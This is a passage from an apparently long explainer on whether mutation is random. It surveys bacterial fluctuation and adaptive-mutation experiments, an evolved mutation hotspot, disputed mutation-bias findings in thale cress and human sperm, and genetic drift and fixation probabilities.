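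The Lederbergs compared this to how breeders choose roosters for an egg-laying flock by how well their relatives lay. They repeated the experiment with the antibiotic streptomycin and got resistant bacteria after six rounds. The streptomycin-resistant strain was still sensitive to the virus, and the virus-resistant strains were still sensitive to streptomycin, so the handling had not made the bacteria resistant to everything. These results did not depend on a theory of how the counts should vary, and they answer the objection about differences between tubes. They show that the resistance arose and was inherited in bacteria that had no use for it.

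Some bacteria do acquire heritable immunity from contact with a virus. CRISPR–Cas, a defence system that biologists discovered much later, inserts a fragment of an invading virus's DNA into the bacterium's own genome, and descendants inherit the fragment and use it to recognise the same virus. *A Frameshift Mutation in wcaJ Associated with Phage Resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae* contrasts this acquired immunity with the spontaneous mutations of the fluctuation test. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that the results of 1943 might have been harder to interpret if Luria and Delbrück had used another strain of bacteria. Luria and Delbrück claimed to have proved spontaneous mutation only in their own case and left open whether it was the general rule.

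### Starving bacteria that seemed to mutate to order

Experiments with a deadly virus could not test whether bacteria would produce a helpful mutation if they survived for several days. The virus killed sensitive cells so quickly that any bacterium that formed a colony must have been resistant when it reached the plate. *Some fluctuation tests demonstrate that mutations can occur*, from the online text Frozen Evolution, explains that in the 1980s the British geneticist John Cairns and his colleagues instead used conditions that stopped bacteria from multiplying without killing them.

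In the best-known case, Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller (1988) put *Escherichia coli* with a faulty gene for digesting lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. Discover's *Survival of the Mutable* reports that the starving bacteria produced as many lactose-digesting mutants as would be expected after 100 rounds of division, although they had no food to let them divide. The 1988 paper, *The origin of mutants*, suggested that such cells might be able to produce, or selectively keep, the mutations that suited their situation. This idea became known as the directed mutation hypothesis.

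*The origin of the logic of adaptive mutations* (Danchin and Sekowska, 2026) traces similar observations to 1906. Max Neisser had found a strain of *E. coli* that could not ferment lactose and formed white colonies on a plate containing an indicator dye. After three or four days on lactose, red colonies of fermenting bacteria appeared on top of the white ones. His student Rudolf Massini showed that descendants of the red colonies could still ferment lactose, even after growing without it for a long time. The Lederbergs mentioned this strain in 1952 as a difficult case for their method, because new mutants would keep arising on the test plate and hide any existing ones.

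Biologists have proposed several explanations in which mutations occur at random. One possibility is that a starving cell's DNA is constantly undergoing small changes, most of which the cell soon repairs. If a change happens to let the cell grow, the cell copies its DNA, and the change becomes permanent before it can be repaired. The mutations that last would then be the useful ones.

Another possibility is that stress raises the mutation rate. A bacterium with damaged DNA activates the SOS response, which repairs damage but also introduces errors. The review *What is mutation?* attributes Cairns's results to stress responses that increase mutation, and argues that organisms from bacteria to humans have similar mechanisms. It also reports the common objection that the extra errors may be an unavoidable by-product of repair, not an adaptation for evolving faster.

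*The Origin of Mutants Under Selection* (Maisnier-Patin and Roth, 2015) argues that the results may not require a higher mutation rate. The paper discusses a later version of the experiment, by Cairns and Patricia Foster, in which the faulty gene was "leaky", meaning it still allowed a little lactose digestion. The gene was on a plasmid, a small circle of DNA separate from the main chromosome, and a cell can carry several copies of a plasmid. Cells with more copies get more energy from the lactose, which lets them make still more copies. Each new copy is another chance for an ordinary error to correct the gene, even if the error rate per copy is unchanged.

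In any case, the plasmid is a reason for caution. Begley reported evidence in *Darwin, Call Your Office* that the system for transferring such plasmids between bacteria becomes more active in starving cells. A result that depends on this activity may not apply to other genes, let alone to animals.

Researchers still disagree about the last two explanations (reviewed by Maisnier-Patin and Roth and in *What is mutation?*). But either could account for the excess of useful mutants even if the cell can't tell which mutation it needs.

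### More mutations and better-aimed mutations

A higher mutation rate under stress is easily confused with mutation aimed at a need. Suppose a starving bacterium could undergo one mutation that would let it digest lactose and 1,000 equally likely ones that would not. If stress raises the mutation rate tenfold, each of these mutations occurs in ten times as many cells, so the useful one still accounts for 1 in 1,001 mutations. Mutation aimed at the need would raise that proportion.

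Counting colonies on lactose cannot show whether mutations arise blindly or in response to a need, because only cells with the useful mutation grow into colonies. The rest stay invisible or die, so a process that produces many different mutations blindly can appear to produce only the useful one. To tell which is happening, researchers have to count unhelpful mutations in cells under the same stress. They also have to check whether the useful mutation becomes more common in cells starved without lactose, where the mutation would not help them.

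Danchin and Sekowska propose a mechanism that lies between a general increase in mutations and mutations aimed at a need. Proteins decay with age, so a cell that has stopped growing must keep replacing them. To do this, it transcribes the relevant genes, opening the DNA double helix to copy the instructions, and opened DNA is more likely to mutate. Mutations would therefore be concentrated in the genes an ageing cell uses to maintain itself, and some might let it feed on something new. If they are right, where mutations occur depends partly on the cell's circumstances. The mutations within those genes could still be good, bad or useless, and only cells with mutations that allow growth would leave descendants.

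### A mutation hotspot that evolved in the laboratory

Even if no mutation responds to a present need, past selection can change which mutations are common. *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) reports a three-year experiment in which this happened. "Evolvability" is the capacity to produce heritable variation that aids adaptation.

The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can take two forms in still broth. One overproduces cellulose and builds a mat at the surface, and the other makes no cellulose. Each creates conditions that favor the other. A mat provides a place for cells without cellulose to colonise, and those cells use up oxygen in the liquid, which gives an advantage to any mutant that can form a mat at the surface. Barnett and colleagues used this to force repeated switches:

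1. They put a single mat-forming type in a vial of broth and left it for six days.
2. They spread a diluted sample on agar, where the two forms make different-looking colonies, and searched for a mutant without cellulose.
3. They started a new vial from one such colony, waited three days and searched for a mat-forming mutant.
4. They repeated the cycle, always starting from one colony, so that every switch required a fresh mutation.

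If a lineage failed to produce the required form, the researchers declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage chosen at random. The experiment had four groups, each with eight lineages that all descended from a single type. One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, a lineage with a broken DNA-repair gene took over, and mutation rates across the genome rose 300-fold and 350-fold. The remaining group went through 80 switches and became much better at switching, with no increase in its general mutation rate.

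In that group, the researchers identified 548 mutations in 84 genes. One gene, *pflu0185*, came to account for 306 of 520 switches, and in 186 of these the cell had gained or lost copies of the seven-letter sequence GGTGCCC near the start of the gene. Once these changes became common, the proportion of lineages that died out at each switch fell from 26 to 10 per cent. At a constant risk of 26 per cent, a lineage has about a 5 per cent chance of surviving ten switches in a row, compared with about 35 per cent at a risk of 10 per cent.

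The gene's protein breaks down a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters shift how everything after them is read. The cell can no longer make a working protein, so the signal builds up and the cell forms mats. Losing the seven extra letters repairs the gene and switches the cell back. Gaining two more copies of those letters also repairs it, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three.

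Such sequences gain and lose copies easily because the two strands of DNA can separate and rejoin out of step, with a repeat on one strand paired to the neighbouring repeat on the other. The more repeats there are, the more often this happens. With one extra copy, the rate of these errors in the gene was about 450 times that in the original bacterium, and with five extra copies it was more than 10,000 times.

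The hotspot developed gradually. The gene had accumulated 24 mutations before the lineages that took over began to spread, and each mutation had switched the cell from one form to the other. Some turned mats on by weakening the protein. Others compensated by increasing the gene's activity, which turned mats off again. By the end of this series, before the gene had any extra copy of the repeat, the cell was transcribing the gene 30 times as much as the original bacterium did, and the gene was gaining and losing letters three times as often. Barnett and colleagues measured both quantities in a series of strains and found that they rose together, consistent with earlier evidence that transcription makes DNA more prone to mutation.

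### Selection among lineages and the appearance of foresight

A bacterium with the hotspot seems prepared for a change that has not happened yet. While it is still forming mats, it already produces descendants that can do without them, and those descendants will start the population in the next vial. Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), a press statement on the study, presents the result as a challenge to the view that evolution has no foresight. The paper more cautiously describes natural selection as blind and the foresight as an appearance.

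The appearance comes from selection at two levels. Within a vial, selection favored whichever cells grew best at the time. Between vials, it favored lineages whose mutations made the next switch easier, because the others were more likely to die out. Among cells that had just become mat-formers, those with the first duplication of the repeat were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as those with any other mutation, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 13 times. Many other mutations broke the gene just as effectively and were equally good for the cell at that moment, but some were very hard to reverse, and their lineages died out.

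Barnett and colleagues then made the test harder. They started 32 lineages from a bacterium with one extra copy of the repeat, cut the population size to one-thirtieth and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed to switch back the next day. Lineages that had instead gained copies survived and replaced them. After ten switches, the lineages had an average of eight extra copies, and some had 16.

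The hotspot does not respond to the state of the broth. Colonies with five extra repeats developed visible patches of the other form when left on agar for 72 hours, although the experiment required no switch there. If the researchers stopped alternating the two requirements, the bacteria would presumably keep producing the wrong form at a high rate. Variation in these lineages is directed in a limited sense, because mutations that were useful in the past now make up a larger share of all mutations. Nothing in the cell represents future conditions, so this bias helps only as long as they resemble past ones.

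Selection among lineages is usually weak compared with selection among individuals, so many biologists doubt that evolvability often evolves as an adaptation. Wagner (2023), in *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein*, describes a way around this problem. A mutation that spreads because it helps its carrier can, as a side effect, make later mutations more likely to help. By his definition, a beneficial mutation enhances evolvability only if it raises the average fitness of the mutants one further step away by more than its own benefit. If it adds 0.1 to fitness and every later mutant is also just 0.1 fitter than it would have been without the first mutation, the effects of later mutations have not changed.

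Wagner searched measurements of nearly 8,000 variants of a bacterial protein and found that only 681 of 175,552 single changes, or 0.39 per cent, met this standard. But after such a change, 36 per cent of further mutations were beneficial on average, compared with 21 per cent before it. In simulated evolution on the same data, populations that happened to acquire one of these mutations reached higher fitness within three steps. Like Wagner's mutations, the 24 early mutations in *pflu0185* were each immediately useful to the cell, so selection among lineages did not have to overcome a disadvantage to the cell to preserve them.

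The hotspot evolved in only one of the four groups, so the experiment shows that this outcome is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. Barnett and colleagues also call their procedure contrived, because they strictly enforced the death and replacement of lineages, and they expect such stringent conditions to be limited in nature. They think disease-causing bacteria come closest to these conditions. The host's immune system repeatedly kills most of an infecting population, and the survivors have to produce new surface features to avoid the next attack. Many of these bacteria have the same kind of repeats in genes that affect how they interact with their surroundings.

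## Mutation rates in plants, microbes and human sperm

The mutation hotspot in *Pseudomonas* evolved in a single gene, under conditions that researchers imposed for three years. In *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2022), Monroe, Srikant and colleagues made a much broader claim about thale cress, a small weed that geneticists often study. They argued that past selection has lowered the plant's mutation rate in the genes where mutations do the most harm, and that this challenges the view of mutation as directionless. The biologist Edward Cox had proposed something similar in 1972, according to ScienceAlert's *Scientists Put a Controversial Idea About Evolution to The Test. It Failed*.

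### Counting mutations before selection removes them

Comparing the DNA of wild plants cannot easily show whether essential genes mutate less often than other genes. Essential genes would differ little between plants even if they mutated just as often, because plants with a broken essential gene die without passing on the mutation. Researchers therefore use mutation-accumulation lines. They start many lines from one ancestor and, in every generation, randomly pick one offspring from each line to be the next parent. A harmful mutation is then as likely to be passed on as a harmless one, unless it kills or sterilises its carrier.

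Monroe and colleagues reanalysed 107 plant lines that earlier researchers had grown from single seeds for 24 generations. They counted both inherited mutations and somatic ones, which arise in a plant's body as it grows. They then looked for the same patterns in 400 new lines from eight founders and in existing data from other plants, including data from 64 leaves of two individuals.

Plants wind their DNA around proteins called histones, which carry small chemical tags. One tag, H3K4me1, is common in essential genes, and Monroe and colleagues found fewer mutations where it was present. Earlier studies had linked the tag to DNA repair. Monroe's team proposed that the tag attracts repair proteins, which correct more of the damage in tagged stretches of DNA, so fewer changes become permanent.

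This mechanism would avoid an old theoretical objection. Any one gene mutates so rarely that lowering the rate in that gene alone brings almost no benefit, so drift would overwhelm selection for the lower rate. Protecting all tagged genes at once brings a larger benefit. Monroe and colleagues estimated that the tagged essential genes contain three times as much coding DNA as selection would need to favor such a mechanism, assuming it cuts mutation by 30 per cent.

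### Half, two-thirds and 37 per cent

Mutations were 58 per cent less frequent inside genes than in the DNA between them. A model based on histone tags and other features accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in mutation frequency around genes. That figure describes an average profile over thousands of genes, so the model may not predict the mutation rate of a particular gene as well.

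In the main text, Monroe and colleagues report that the observed mutation rate was 37 per cent lower in essential genes, apparently compared with other genes of known function. The abstract gives a different figure. They found the same pattern in introns, the stretches within genes that do not code for protein. Because selection on introns is weaker, they took this as evidence that selection had not removed the missing mutations.

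The abstract gives a reduction in mutation of "two-thirds in essential genes" without specifying the comparison, and the main text doesn't explain the figure. The comparison may be with the DNA between genes. If genes in general have half the mutation rate of that DNA, and essential genes have a rate 37 per cent lower again, then essential genes have 0.5 × 0.63, or about 0.32, of the rate between genes, a reduction of about two-thirds. This is only a guess, and if the reduction for genes in general is 58 per cent instead of half, the reduction for essential genes is 74 per cent. The *Author Correction* that Monroe, Srikant and colleagues published in 2023 changed one sentence of the methods but neither figure. The 37 per cent is the better figure to quote because its meaning is clearer.

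### Errors that look like mutations

A sequencing machine reads DNA in short pieces, and software matches each piece to a reference genome. A somatic mutation may appear in only a few of the pieces that cover its position, and a reading error can look the same. Monroe and colleagues discarded more than 90 per cent of the candidate mutations to remove errors. If the remaining errors were spread unevenly along the genome, they could create a trend unrelated to mutation.

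In 2023 a team from Nanjing and Bath argued in *Nature* that this had happened. *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation* (2023), Nanjing University's summary of the critique, reports that the team found abundant errors and that the trends did not hold up when they used only the better-quality data. The team also said that the data did not show the well-known high mutation rate of the base C when it carries a chemical tag called a methyl group. Monroe and colleagues had reported a link between this tag and mutation.

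Liu and Zhang had already criticised the handling of the data in 2022. They also found no lower mutation rate in the essential genes of yeast or humans, as Radrizzani and Hurst (2026) recount in *The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate*.

Monroe and colleagues admitted a mistake in their analysis of the 64 leaves. Sequencing machines usually read a fragment of DNA from both ends, but the team's code had used the reads from one end twice. An error in a single read could therefore appear to be confirmed by a second. They replied that sequencing errors alone still could not explain the distribution of the supposed mutations. ScienceAlert quotes them as saying that the errors they had overlooked "are insufficient to invalidate our conclusions".

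The mistake affected only one of several data sets, so correcting it does not refute the claim. But the critics' reanalysis is weak evidence too. Hurst, one of the critics, and Radrizzani acknowledge that it used so few reliable mutations that it was "greatly underpowered", so it could easily have missed a real difference. The question is still open for thale cress itself.

### Rare variants and loaded dice

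Monroe and colleagues also analyzed the DNA of 1,135 wild thale cress plants using Tajima's *D*, a statistic that is negative when an unusually large share of the variants in a population are rare. They reasoned that selection makes *D* more negative by keeping harmful variants rare, while a low mutation rate makes it less negative by producing fewer new variants. *D* was less negative inside genes, which they attributed to a lower mutation rate there.

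Charlesworth and Jensen (2022), in *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana*, showed that selection could produce the same pattern. Selection removes a very harmful variant so quickly that even a large sample seldom includes it as a rare variant. Genes then have fewer variants in total, which tends to bring *D* closer to zero. In their model, the mutation rate was the same everywhere and 55 per cent of the sites in genes were under selection, yet *D* was closer to zero inside genes for a wide range of strengths of selection. This undermines the argument from wild plants, but they did not assess the evidence from the mutation-accumulation lines.

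Monroe and colleagues had compared mutation in thale cress to rolling loaded dice, with harmful results less likely and beneficial ones more likely. Charlesworth and Jensen also questioned this analogy, because they could not see how the proposed bias would make beneficial mutations more common relative to harmful ones. For example, an essential gene might produce 50 harmful mutations and 5 beneficial ones, while a less important gene produces 10 and 1. Halving the essential gene's mutation rate changes the totals from 60 harmful and 6 beneficial to 35 and 3.5, which is still ten to one. Beneficial mutations become relatively more common only if the unprotected genes produce a higher proportion of them.

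Even if that were so, the plant would not be producing mutations in response to a need. Charlesworth and Jensen point out that biologists have long known mutation rates differ along the genome, and that standard theory allows for this. They regard lower rates inside genes as a special case of a familiar process, selection for more accurate DNA copying and repair.

### *E. coli* and yeast

Microbes offer a cleaner test because researchers can grow many lines for thousands of generations, but normal bacteria mutate very rarely. *Effects of selection on gene expression variation and mutation accumulation lines*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, describes an experiment in which 220 lines of *E. coli* grown for 36 days accumulated only 232 mutations in total. Many researchers have therefore used strains that mutate much faster because they lack mismatch repair, a system that corrects copying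 errors. But these strains are poorly suited to testing whether repair protects important genes. Radrizzani and Hurst found that removing mismatch repair can reverse the relationship between a gene's activity and its mutation rate.

They instead pooled more than 3,500 mutations from experiments on *E. coli* with working mismatch repair. Of these, 2,577 were in the coding parts of genes. ScienceAlert reports that they had about 4,600 mutations for yeast. They divided the number of mutations in each gene by its length and compared the result with two measures of the gene's importance: whether the cell can live without it, and how much of its protein the cell makes.

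*E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, but the data included only 2,577 mutations, so many genes had none. As a result, the standard statistical method misleadingly indicated that longer genes have more mutations per letter, with a correlation of 0.127. Radrizzani and Hurst then reassigned the mutations at random 10,000 times, always to a site with the same base and the same neighbours on either side. The random data showed almost the same correlation. Short genes often have no mutations simply because they are short, and this had produced the correlation. They compared the other correlations with random data in the same way.

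Essential genes and genes for abundant proteins did not have lower mutation rates in either *E. coli* or yeast. In *E. coli*, the correlation between being non-essential and having more mutations was 0.007, and it fell to zero after adjustment for other factors. Heavily transcribed *E. coli* genes may mutate slightly less, but yeast showed a weak trend in the opposite direction. Yeast genes copied late in the cell cycle mutated more often, as earlier work had shown.

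Even in these experiments, selection may have removed some mutations before anyone could count them. Researchers start each round from one cell, but that cell first grows into a colony, where a fast-growing mutant leaves more descendants than a slow-growing one. *Selection bias in colony-based microbial mutation accumulation lines*, a 2026 preprint, notes that 40 published tests on normal microbes had found no significant sign of this. The preprint pooled 10,856 mutations and found that those that change a protein were 7.7 per cent less common than those that leave it unchanged. It calls this figure provisional because most of the studies had not allowed for some kinds of mutation being more frequent than others.

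This bias would tend to make important genes appear to mutate less, because harmful mutations in them are the most likely to be lost. Radrizzani and Hurst didn't see a lower rate in important genes, so selection bias could explain their result only if these genes actually mutate more than others and selection hid the excess. They also looked for signs of selection in their *E. coli* data. Mutations that cut a protein short, which selection should remove first, were slightly more common than expected.

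The study doesn't rule out an effect in thale cress, because the mechanism that Monroe and colleagues proposed depends on histones, which bacteria such as *E. coli* lack. Bacteria do provide some support for their other finding, that genes mutate less than the DNA between them. In *E. coli*, mismatch repair works mainly on genes, and the difference in mutation rate disappears without the repair system. Researchers have not confirmed outside thale cress that the most important genes mutate less than other genes.

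### The sickle-cell mutation in sperm

A lower mutation rate in important genes would not make any particular beneficial mutation more common. *De novo mutation rates at the single-mutation resolution* (Melamed, Nov and colleagues, 2022) reported a more surprising result about a single change in human DNA, from A to T in *HBB*, a gene that codes for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. One copy of the mutation gives substantial protection against severe malaria, and two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. The mutation is common in Africa and is a standard textbook example of selection acting on random mutation.

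Studies that compare children with their parents cannot measure how often one chosen mutation arises, because a child has only a few dozen new mutations in the whole genome. The researchers, led by Adi Livnat at the University of Haifa, looked for it in sperm:

1. They extracted DNA equivalent to 60–80 million sperm from each donor.
2. They added an enzyme that cuts the normal sequence at the site of interest but leaves many mutant sequences intact.
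3. They attached a unique barcode to each surviving strand, copied it several times and sequenced the copies.
4. They counted a mutation only if it appeared in several copies of the same original strand, because a copying or reading error is unlikely to recur.

They also examined the same sequence in *HBD*, a closely related gene that contributes less than 3 per cent of adult haemoglobin and is not thought to affect resistance to malaria. The 12 donors provided 11 samples, because one sample combined sperm from two African men.

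| Gene | African samples with the mutation | European samples with the mutation |
|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 3 of 7 | 0 of 4 |
| *HBD* | 0 of 7 | 0 of 4 |

The three positive samples contained nine copies of the mutation altogether, but only three separate mutations are certain. If a mutation occurs in a cell that later gives rise to many sperm, they all inherit it, much as a single early mutation produced hundreds of resistant bacteria in some of Luria and Delbrück's cultures.

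This greatly affects what the comparison can show. The published rates imply that the African donors supplied about 57 per cent of the *HBB* genes examined. If the true rate were the same in both groups, nine separate mutations would all fall among the Africans less than 1 per cent of the time, while three would do so about 19 per cent of the time. Counting samples instead of genes gives a similar answer, since three samples drawn at random from the eleven would all be African in 35 of 165 cases, or 21 per cent.

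The evidence that Africans produce the sickle-cell mutation more often than Europeans is weak. Melamed and colleagues report a probability of 0.023, below the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance, but their test compares the African *HBB* samples with the 15 other combinations of donor and gene taken together. The same kind of test comparing only African and European *HBB* gives about 0.24. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot show whether the contrast is between populations, genes or both.

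The evidence that the site mutates unusually fast is stronger. Among the African donors, the rate was about 35 times the average for changes from A to T elsewhere in the genome. Even if the whole study detected only three separate mutations, the rate among all donors would still be 6.5 times that average.

The African samples also had about 2.6 times as many single-letter changes of all kinds in the *HBB* region. This difference remained significant, though only narrowly (p = 0.043), when the researchers compared donors individually and left out the sickle-cell mutation. The African samples came from a fertility clinic in Accra and the European ones from an American sperm bank, so the groups differed in environment as well as ancestry. Melamed and colleagues reply that a general influence such as age or pesticides should affect the entire genome, and that known differences between continents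 in the overall mutation rate are far smaller.

A mutation can arise often without being useful. The most frequent mutation in the study was a three-letter deletion called Hb-Leiden. Across all donors, it arose in *HBB* about four times as often as the sickle-cell mutation. It occurred in both genes and in both groups of men, and the researchers do not credit it with protecting against malaria.

Selection is still needed to explain why the sickle-cell mutation is common, despite the high rate at which it arises. The rate among the African donors was about 1 in 21 million, so a thousand generations of mutation without selection would bring the mutation's frequency to only about 0.005 per cent.

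### A mutation against sleeping sickness

In *De novo rates of a Trypanosoma-resistant mutation in two human populations* (2025), Melamed, Shemer and colleagues applied the method to another gene, *APOL1*. A change from A to G in this gene protects against the parasitic disease African sleeping sickness but greatly raises the risk of kidney disease in people with two copies. Of all the mutations they could observe in the region, this one arose most often, and its rate exceeded the average for its mutation type by the largest factor. It was also significantly more frequent in sperm from African donors than in sperm from European donors.

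A similar result in a second gene makes the first less likely to be a fluke. But largely the same team did both studies, using the same method, and both times chose a mutation already known to be beneficial in Africa. If African samples had more mutations in such regions for any reason, both studies would seem to show that mutations arise more often where they are useful. Testing a mutation that has been beneficial in Europe but not in Africa would help separate the two explanations. Livnat's hypothesis predicts that it would arise more often in European men, but if African samples have a higher rate in general, it should arise more often in African men.

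In their 2022 paper, Melamed and colleagues consider the possibility that some people's *HBB* gene is fragile at this point and that the mutation's benefit is a coincidence. They think selection is unlikely to have directly raised the rate of a single mutation, because the higher rate would bring too little benefit. Livnat prefers a third explanation, in which a population's genes and their regulation evolve together over many generations, and the molecular processes involved also make particular mutations more likely. For example, cells sometimes edit the RNA copy of a gene, and this editing might raise the chance of the same change in the DNA. He and his colleagues say they have yet to investigate whether anything like this happens in *HBB*, and they do not claim that malaria prompts a man's cells to make the right mutation.

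### How uneven mutation can steer adaptation

Uneven mutation rates can influence the course of adaptation even if they are unrelated to which mutations would help, as the biologists Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus argued in 2001. A beneficial mutation has to occur before selection can favor it, and most new mutations disappear by chance while still rare. The rate at which a mutation becomes established is therefore proportional to how often it occurs multiplied by its chance of escaping early loss. For a small advantage, that chance is roughly proportional to the size of the advantage.

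Suppose mutation A occurs ten times as often as mutation B, but B is twice as beneficial. A then becomes established at a relative rate of 10 × 1 and B at 1 × 2, so A becomes established first in five cases out of six. The effect of mutation rate is strongest when beneficial mutations are rare. In a very large population, both mutations are likely to be present at the same time, and selection will usually favor B.

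*Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria* (Horton and Taylor, 2023) reviews evidence that mutation bias can influence adaptation. It cites work by Cano and colleagues on yeast, *E. coli* and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, in which the most common kinds of mutation were also well represented among adaptive changes. Mutation bias can also work against selection. Bacterial mutation tends to replace G and C with A and T, perhaps in all species, yet some bacteria have genomes rich in G and C.

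These biases have mostly mechanical causes, which don't depend on how a mutation would affect the cell. Horton and Taylor report that the efficiency of mismatch repair in *E. coli* varies about 43-fold depending on a base and its two neighbours. *Extended sequence context shapes mutational bias in Escherichia coli* adds that DNA hundreds of letters away can affect how often a base mutates.

*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes how Deepa Agashe and her colleagues changed the mutation bias of *E. coli* by engineering strains that produced different mixtures of mutations. Strains that made more of the types that are rare in normal *E. coli* had access to a wider range of beneficial mutations. In strains that made even more of the common types, the supply of beneficial mutations fell by as much as a factor of ten. A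 likely reason is that normal *E. coli* has been producing the common types for a long time, so selection has already had the chance to keep the best of them.

A larger share of beneficial mutations does not by itself show that mutation is aimed at a need, although it would have been a sign of this in the experiments on starving bacteria. Mutations in Agashe's strains were more often beneficial because the strains made types of change that had previously been rare. The strains could not sense which changes would help.

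### Which kind of randomness is in dispute

All these studies indicate that some mutations are more likely than others, which biologists had accepted long before. Mutation-biased adaptation requires only this, and it is compatible with mutation that is random with respect to fitness.

If Monroe and colleagues are right about thale cress, mutation rates are also correlated with the harm that mutations do on average. The plant's mutations would then not be random under a definition that rules out such a correlation. But the plant would protect the same genes even when a change in one of them would be useful, so a mutation would still be no more likely to occur because it would help. The results from *E. coli* and yeast suggest that the correlation does not hold in all organisms.

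The sperm studies come closer to challenging the view that mutation is random, because they concern individual mutations and the populations in which those mutations are useful. A reliable difference between populations would link a mutation's rate to its value in the environment where people's ancestors lived, but it would not show that present need affects the rate. To test that, researchers would have to compare men of similar ancestry who live with and without malaria.

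## Chance survival in populations of fruit flies

Whether a mutation becomes common depends only partly on how often it arises, because many mutations, even helpful ones, disappear by chance while they are rare. The effect of chance is hard to separate from selection and migration in the wild, so the geneticist Peter Buri studied it in small laboratory populations of fruit flies.

Buri published the results in 1956 as *Gene frequency in small populations of mutant Drosophila*. According to slides from the University of Mainz (2013), he kept 105 populations of 16 flies each under constant conditions for 19 generations of about two weeks. He followed two versions of a gene, bw and bw75. Flies with two copies of bw, two of bw75 or one of each have different eye colours, so Buri could count the copies by looking at the flies. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Populations diverge in allelic frequency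 and become fixed for one allele*, adds that each population had eight males and eight females, and that bw75 started at a frequency of one half.

Every population therefore began with 16 copies of bw75 out of 32. Over the generations the populations diverged, and in some only one version remained. If bw75 had given flies a large advantage, it would have tended to become more common in all the populations, since they lived under the same conditions.

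A small advantage could still have gone undetected. At the rate these populations drifted, an advantage of 1 per cent per copy would have raised the average frequency across all 105 by only about 3 percentage points in 19 generations, a change that chance alone could easily produce.

### Why small populations drift faster

Suppose that each of the 32 gene copies in a new generation comes from a randomly chosen copy in the previous one. The expected number of bw75 copies in the first generation is 16, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The chance of getting exactly 16 is only 14 per cent, so the frequency changes in about six populations in seven. The next generation is a sample from the new frequency, with no tendency to return to one half. If a population has only two copies left, it has a 13 per cent chance of losing both in a single generation. After that, only a mutation or a migrant can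 bring the variant back.

In a population of N individuals with two gene copies each, the standard deviation of the change in a variant's frequency in one generation is √(p(1 − p)/2N), where p is the current frequency. When p is one half, this is 8.8 percentage points for 16 flies and 0.88 points for 1,600. Chance affects each fly's reproduction just as much in the larger population, but good and bad luck cancel out more completely.

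Drift also removes variation at a predictable rate. Heterozygosity is the chance that two gene copies picked at random from a population differ, and in Buri's flies it began at one half. Two copies in the new generation have a 1 in 2N chance of coming from the same parental copy, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two copies picked from the previous generation. Expected heterozygosity therefore falls by a factor of 1 − 1/(2N) each generation. It halves in about 22 generations in a population of 16 flies and in nearly 1,400 in a population of 1,000.

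Real populations usually drift faster than this calculation implies, because some parents have far more offspring than random sampling would give them. A population's "effective population size" is the size of the ideal population that would drift equally fast. The University of Mainz slides compare Buri's results with theoretical curves for 32 gene copies (16 ideal flies) and 23 gene copies (11 or 12 ideal flies). In theory, about a fifth of the populations would have lost one version of the gene by generation 19 if they drifted like 16 ideal flies, and more than a third if they drifted like 11 or 12.

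### The chance that a new mutation reaches fixation

A new mutation starts as one copy among 2N. If it is neutral, meaning it has no effect on fitness, its chance of fixation is 1/(2N). This is because all the copies in some distant generation will descend from one of today's copies, and each of today's copies is equally likely to be that ancestor.

Now suppose that the mutation helps. An individual with one copy leaves on average 1 + s times as many offspring as an individual with none, and an individual with two copies leaves 1 + 2s times as many. If the effective population size is N, the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura's formula gives:

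**chance of fixation = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))**

With s = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the numerator is 0.0198 and the denominator is almost exactly 1. The mutation has about a 2 per cent chance of fixation, so about 98 of every 100 such helpful mutations are lost.

For a small advantage in a large population, a new mutation's chance of fixation is roughly 2s, as the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane found in 1927. Most losses happen early. If the number of copies that one copy leaves follows the usual distribution for rare, independent events (the Poisson distribution), the chance that it leaves none is e^(−(1+s)), or 36 per cent when s is 0.01. For a neutral mutation, the chance is only slightly higher, at 37 per cent. If u is the chance that a copy's line survives indefinitely, then 1 − u = e^(−(1+s)u), because the line dies out only if the lines of all the copies it leaves die out. For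 small s, the solution is close to 2s. Chance matters much less once the mutation is common. In the same example, a mutation that reaches a tenth of the population has a 98 per cent chance of fixation.

The formula also works for harmful mutations, for which s is negative:

| Population size | Helpful mutation (s = 0.01) | Neutral mutation | Harmful mutation (s = −0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
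| 100 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.05% | practically 0 |

In a population of ten, a 1 per cent advantage or disadvantage makes little difference to a mutation's chance of reaching fixation. In a population of 1,000, a mutation with that advantage is 40 times as likely as a neutral one to reach fixation, and a mutation with that disadvantage has almost no chance.

Traits affect a variant's odds of spreading, but selection does not guarantee that the better variant will spread. The common reply that evolution isn't random because selection isn't random is therefore only partly right. In Dawkins's sentence-breeding program, the best copy always became the next parent, whereas most improvements in a real population are lost. Selection becomes reliable when the same improvement arises many times. If it has a 2 per cent chance of spreading each time, 50 separate occurrences give a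 64 per cent chance that at least one spreads.

Chance can also overwhelm selection on variants that are already common. Angus, who studied selection and drift together in very small fly populations, cites a 1954 paper by Kerr and Wright as concluding that accumulated chance changes may balance or outweigh selection. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* uses the term "drift barrier" for the point beyond which further improvements bring too little benefit for selection to overcome drift. A population near this barrier stops improving before it reaches the best possible form, and its average form wanders over time.

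### Are drift and selection two processes?

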